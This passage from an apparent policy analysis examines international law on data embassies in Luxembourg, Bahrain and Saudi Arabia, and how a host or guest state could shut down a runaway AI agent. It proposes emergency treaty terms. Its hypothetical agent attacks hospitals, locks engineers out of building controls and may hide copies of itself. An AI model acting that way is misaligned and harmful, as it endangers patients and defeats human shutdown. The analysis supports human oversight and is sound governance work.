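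An outside state that acts with Luxembourg's consent does not infringe Luxembourg's sovereignty and is not bound by the 2017 treaty. But Luxembourg could not avoid its own treaty obligations by inviting foreign engineers to do the work, because it would still owe Estonia a functioning room and protection against intrusion. If another state put its engineers at Luxembourg's disposal to exercise Luxembourg's authority, their acts would count as Luxembourg's own.

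The outside state takes less legal risk. Under Article 16 of the 2001 articles, a state that helps another break a rule is responsible only if the act would also be wrongful if the helping state did it. Helping Luxembourg breach a treaty that binds only Luxembourg and Estonia does not meet that test. But under Article 18, an outside state that knowingly forced Luxembourg to breach the treaty would be responsible even though the treaty did not bind it. Estonia could also claim that the outside state had violated its sovereignty, particularly if the operation destroyed data.

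If Luxembourg has not consented to a foreign operation, the outside state should first ask it to disconnect the agent itself. As long as Luxembourg is willing and able to do so in time, a foreign operation is not the only way to stop the agent, so a plea of necessity fails. If Luxembourg refuses, or if the agent has locked engineers out of the building's control systems, a remote operation that targeted only the agent's machines would have a fair chance of qualifying as necessary. The case would be harder to make if the operation also targeted Estonia's servers, unless the outside state could show that the agent was using them too.

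An outside state could lawfully launch an airstrike only if an armed attack gave it a right of self-defense against targets in Luxembourg, and a private firm's runaway agent would rarely create that right. If the strike began an armed conflict, the building would also have to be a military objective. The attacker could not easily claim ignorance of Estonia's records, because Luxembourg and Estonia have both publicized the site.

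## Newer hosting arrangements, protected AI computing and terms for emergencies

Luxembourg and Estonia could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing in advance what each may do if an AI system in the building gets out of control. No publicly known hosting agreement contains such terms. Governments have drawn up several new arrangements since 2017, and some change who has the authority to stop a system. A few are also meant to attract AI computing, so the system a government needs to stop could be inside the protected site.

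### Monaco's copy in Luxembourg

Monaco was the second country to set up a data embassy in Luxembourg. The two governments signed a partnership on digital innovation in December 2018 and the hosting agreement on July 15, 2021. Luxembourg published the law approving the agreement on December 8, 2022, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi no. 7957* (2022). According to Luxembourg.public.lu, the guarantees of immunity follow Estonia's model. If the emergency rules also follow that model, Luxembourg could enter Monaco's premises in a fire without asking permission but could not search the archives.

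Estonia started with copies of ten datasets. Monaco keeps a "digital twin" of its whole government cloud at Bissen, which presumably includes the software that runs its services as well as the data. That should make it easier to restart those services from Luxembourg, but a shutdown there could also interrupt more of them. Estonian World reported that Estonia's room is at a different site, so closing one building should not cut off both countries.

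### Bahrain's law for foreign cloud customers

Bahrain wrote one law for all foreign customers instead of negotiating with each government. *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018) lets the cabinet designate foreign states and data centers. When a customer from a designated state stores content in a designated data center, that content falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of the customer's home state. That state's courts and authorities can, for example, order the cloud company in Bahrain to disclose or preserve the content. The company must send Bahrain's attorney general a copy of any such order as soon as practicable.

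The customer can be a ministry or a private company. "Customer content" includes software, complete copies of a computer's programs and settings, and any results the customer computes in the cloud. The definition is broad enough to cover an AI model and everything it produces, although the decree does not mention AI.

If an American company's AI agent got out of control in a Bahraini data center, and Bahrain had designated the United States, US authorities could probably order the cloud company to stop the agent. The decree's examples are orders about access, disclosure and preservation, but the list is not exhaustive. Bahraini courts and prosecutors must help enforce a foreign order only once it can no longer be appealed, which would usually take far too long. In an emergency, the order would work only if the cloud company obeyed it at once.

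Bahrain's own powers are less clear. An order to delete the model would concern customer content, so it would be a matter for the United States. An order to cut the building's power arguably would not be, because the decree gives foreign states authority over content and does not mention electricity or hardware. The cloud company could object that switching off a machine is another way of controlling the software on it. Bahrain probably has the better argument, since the decree never promises customers uninterrupted service.

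For the same reason, the decree would give little protection to a foreign ministry whose register was in the building. The ministry could object if Bahraini police read its files, but it would have little basis for objecting if they cut off its servers. The decree does not make any room inviolable or create a duty to guard one. Bahrain's cabinet can also remove a state from the list, after which the protection lasts only 120 days, compared with the 24 months' notice in Estonia's treaty. A guest state that wanted more protection could negotiate a treaty, because the decree leaves any additional protection in place.

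Jurisdiction over content also did not help customers whose data AWS could not recover after the 2026 strikes. *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026), an Arab News opinion article about the Gulf's AI plans, argues that planning for geopolitical risk had largely overlooked the physical systems that carry the data.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that falls between Luxembourg's treaties and Bahrain's general law. The finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced the plan in Davos in January 2025, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. In April, the communications regulator, CST, opened a consultation on the draft, which it presented as a way to attract investment in data centers and AI. The draft does not regulate AI systems, despite its title.

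Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a "hub" is either a whole data center or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one. The draft describes three types:

- A private hub is for a foreign government's sole use. The guest state runs it under its own law, on terms that it agrees with Saudi Arabia in a treaty.
- An extended hub is run by an operator, typically a company, for itself or its subscribers. A guest state's law applies, and that state signs a treaty with Saudi Arabia and has to ensure that the operator follows the rules.
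- A virtual hub is a Saudi company's data center for ordinary customers. The law of the customer's home country governs the content, provided that Saudi Arabia has approved that country. No treaty is necessary.

Private hubs would have the most protection. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* reports that the immunities would cover the staff, premises, communications, data and "technology stack", and that the treaty would set the details. Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats such as fire or national emergencies, as O'Connell explains in *KSA*. A runaway AI system fits "national emergencies" more easily than "fire or other emergencies", the wording in Estonia's treaty. But a government can declare a national emergency for many reasons, so a guest state would want the treaty to define the term.

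Lawyers disagree about how far these privileges extend to companies. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* finds the draft unclear on whether extended hubs would have the privileges. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reads the provisions on private hubs as also applying to extended hubs, unless the parties agree otherwise. If the second reading is right, a private AI company could have protections designed for a foreign government, unlike in Luxembourg.

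Saudi Arabia would keep a right to "take action" in virtual hubs if it "reasonably considers" that hosting some content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state. This is the closest any of the arrangements comes to a clause for a runaway AI system. It would easily cover an agent attacking foreign hospitals from a virtual hub. But it also covers interference in another state's internal affairs, and a government could accuse a critical news site of that.

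The Saudi cabinet could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations with the guest state ended. This would not stop an AI agent quickly, because the protections would continue for a transition period. According to Al Tamimi & Company, that period would be 120 days for virtual hubs and would be set by the treaty for private and extended hubs. Saudi officials who needed to act quickly would probably rely on a separate provision, noted by Pinsent Masons, that nothing in the law may prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty.

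Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the draft hub law by late 2026. CMS's undated *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still describes it as a draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists the many AI policies that Saudi regulators issued in the months before July 2026, but not the hub law.

### The Emirates' agreements and the talks with India

The United Arab Emirates has made separate data embassy agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. According to Nighat's *Data embassies* (2026), India has been exploring an arrangement with the Emirates, and Singapore has considered a site in GIFT City, a financial district in the Indian state of Gujarat.

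The Indian-Emirati talks have produced no publicly known terms, so it is not yet clear who could order a shutdown. If the Emirates hosted Indian records, the AWS losses would give India good reason to insist on keeping another copy elsewhere.

### From backup to AI computing

The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) places these arrangements on a four-tier scale. The institute, a think tank that the former British prime minister founded, uses "digital embassy" for sites that do more than store data.

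1. Preservation means keeping a backup from which the state can recover its data.
2. Technical continuity means running essential systems from abroad while the government at home still functions.
3. Operational continuity means serving citizens from abroad even when the normal administration cannot work.
4. Capability means using computing power abroad, including for AI, that the state cannot build at home.

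Estonia's site in Luxembourg began in the first tier and is moving into the second. Estonia's plan to keep governing during an occupation belongs in the third. Ukraine reached the second tier in 2022 without a treaty.

The institute favors digital embassies, so its doubts about them are more persuasive. It considers only the first tier relatively well established and the others "less tested". It also thinks nobody can be certain how well the legal guarantees would hold up under political tension, economic coercion or war. In the fourth tier, the host state's promises may not be enough, because a technology company could withdraw access or a third country could impose an embargo.

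A foreign government running AI on American chips in a Saudi data center would depend on decisions by both the American and Saudi governments. In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 advanced AI chips to the Saudi state investment fund, the first part of a plan for several hundred thousand. The United States had just scrapped a rule restricting exports of such chips to most countries, according to Computer Weekly.

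### When the dangerous AI system is inside the protected site

In the examples so far, the AI agent belonged to another tenant, and Luxembourg could disconnect it without touching anything of Estonia's. In a fourth-tier site, the guest state runs the AI itself. Suppose Estonia installed a large AI model in its Luxembourg room to process pension claims, and the model got out of control and began breaking into hospitals' computers.

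Every machine that the model uses would now be inside Estonia's protected premises. Luxembourg could presume Estonia's approval to enter if the attacks counted as an emergency, but the model would also be protected as part of Estonia's archives, because Estonia would have stored it there deliberately. Luxembourg's officials could not copy the model to study it, and would find it very hard to justify deleting it.

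Luxembourg would be better off in some other respects, because it would know whom to call and Estonia would be legally responsible for what its own ministry did or failed to do. If Estonia refused to act, Luxembourg might also be able to take countermeasures.

Estonia might well hesitate, though. Switching off the model would stop the pension payments that depend on it, and the ministry might no longer have enough staff to process the claims by hand. Ministers would also have to decide quickly whether to believe another government's evidence about their own system.

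A company's AI system in an extended hub would be harder to shut down. The guest state would have to make the operator comply, but it might know little about what the company was running and might have no engineers there. Saudi Arabia might be unable to enter the hub freely.

Cutting the power from outside would stop the model in any of these sites without anyone entering or reading anything. It could also breach a promise to keep the site running, such as Luxembourg's to Estonia or the Saudi draft's pledge to protect a private hub's connectivity and resources. Apart from that method, the host's options depend on the arrangement:

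| Arrangement | Who has clear authority to order a hosted AI system to stop | What the host state could do on its own authority |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg | Estonia | Enter in a fire or other emergency, but not search the archives |
| Monaco in Luxembourg | Monaco | Probably the same |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | The customer's home state | Probably cut the power, but not order the model's deletion |
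| Saudi private hub (draft) | The guest state | Enter in a fire or national emergency |
| Saudi extended hub (draft) | The operator and the guest state | Possibly the same as for a private hub |
| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | The customer's home state | Act against hosting that it reasonably considers harmful |

### Terms that would settle the conflict in advance

A host state and a guest state could resolve most of these questions in a few pages attached to their agreement. The terms below are suggestions, and the time limits are only examples.

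The two states would first have to define an AI emergency. They could agree that one exists when an AI system in the building is killing people or disabling essential services, or is about to, and neither its operator nor its developer can stop it in time. The definition should cover harm outside the building and outside the host state, since Estonia's treaty leaves that open. It should exclude purely financial losses and poor results in a safety test. The host would need to be able to act on its own judgment at first, because arbitration takes months, but it should share its evidence with the guest state the same day.

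Each state would also name a contact who can be reached at all hours and has the authority to approve a power cut. The contact's telephone and email must not depend on the data center. A guest state that fears invasion should name a deputy outside its territory, perhaps an ambassador in a third country. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the host could cut the power. The Tony Blair Institute recommends joint exercises for cyber incidents and other crises, and an exercise held at night would test whether the contacts answer.

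The most important term would let the host cut power but not read disks. The host could disconnect the room's network lines and, if that was not enough, its electricity. It could not remove, copy or search any disks. The outage might last up to 24 hours, and extending it would require the guest state's consent or an emergency arbitrator's approval. If a few minutes' delay is safe, technicians should shut the servers down normally.

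If the guest state itself runs the AI, the agreement also needs a rule about restarting. Cutting the power leaves the model on the disks, so without such a rule the guest state could switch it back on as soon as the power returned. The two governments could agree to restart the registers first, on separate machines, and to keep the model off until both think it is safe.

A second copy of its data would make all of this easier for the guest state to accept. The copy should be recent, be kept outside the host state, and come with enough machines to run urgent services. The guest state could confirm once a year that it had tested the copy, without disclosing its location. The host might reasonably pay part of the cost in return for the right to cut the power.

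The agreement could also give the guest state 48 hours to check its own disks for a hidden copy of the AI agent and report what it found. That should work when the guest state only shares the data center and has no stake in the AI system. If the guest state runs the system itself, its report would be less credible than one from a third-country expert whom both states had chosen beforehand.

The last set of terms would cover sharing a building with large AI systems. A ban would be simplest, but it conflicts with the economics of hosting. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that host states could attract investment in AI computing by combining their own demand with that of guest governments, which would tend to put guest governments' data and large AI systems in the same places. A more realistic rule would require separate power, cooling and network lines for the protected room, so that engineers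 could switch off only the AI tenant's systems.

Existing texts contain parts of these terms:

| Term | Closest existing provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined AI emergency | The Saudi draft's clause on harmful hosting in virtual hubs | Any mention of AI, and a high enough threshold |
| Contact at all hours | Estonia's authorized representative; the duty to warn in the Red Cross agreement | A duty to be reachable, and a rule for when nobody answers |
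| Power but not disks | Estonia's treaty, which allows emergency entry but has no such exception for archives | A right to cut the power |
| Second copy elsewhere | Ukraine's domestic rules on backups | A duty toward the host state |
| Inspection by the guest state | The Saudi draft's duty on guest states to ensure that operators comply | A search on request, with a deadline |
| Rules on sharing a building | The Saudi draft's requirement that a hub be physically isolated | Separate power and cooling, and limits on AI tenants nearby |

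The Saudi draft would also create an official register of hubs. If other governments could consult it in a crisis, they would at least know that a building contained a protected site before acting against it.

### Whether an emergency clause could become a pretext

A guest state may fear that the host will declare a false emergency to put pressure on it. The Tony Blair Institute does not mention emergency clauses, but it warns that a host could use regulatory delays or compliance checks in a trade dispute to make access slower or more expensive. It adds that when a system abroad goes down, it can be hard to tell a technical failure from a political act. If the host cut the power during tariff negotiations and kept its evidence secret, the guest state could not easily prove that the AI emergency was invented.

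A dispute in 2025 made this fear more concrete. In February, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

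In both accounts, Khan lost access but the court as a whole did not. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft or the court made the decision. The case is worrying for a guest state because sanctions from the provider's home country led to an official in another country losing access.

In Internet Policy Review, Nighat argues that a data embassy is only as reliable as the treaty behind it, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies that run the infrastructure. Even Estonia's project relied on Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia. She worries most that data embassies will work just well enough for governments to stop asking who controls the chips and the cloud. An emergency clause in a treaty would not solve this, because it would bind the host state but not the provider or the provider's home government.

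But leaving out the emergency clause would not make the guest state safer. The host would still control the electricity and could still plead necessity under general international law, with no agreed definition of an emergency and no fixed time limit. The dispute over Khan's email did not depend on an emergency clause either. A host that writes the rules alone is also likely to keep more freedom for itself, as Saudi Arabia did in its draft, so a guest state has good reason to negotiate narrower rules.

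The terms could also make a false emergency easier to detect and more expensive for the host. They could require the host to switch off the suspected AI system before touching anyone else's servers, unless that was impossible. The host would then struggle to justify cutting off Estonia's room while the AI company next door kept working. The host could also owe compensation for any outage that arbitrators later found unjustified. The guest state would need a matching contract with the provider, requiring it to reveal who had ordered a shutdown, as far as the law allowed.

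These safeguards would work best for a guest state with a second copy of its data, since it could keep its services running and dispute the evidence later. A government at war whose only complete register is abroad could not wait for compensation. It might sensibly refuse to give the host any right to cut its power, and instead pay for a site in a building with no AI tenants.
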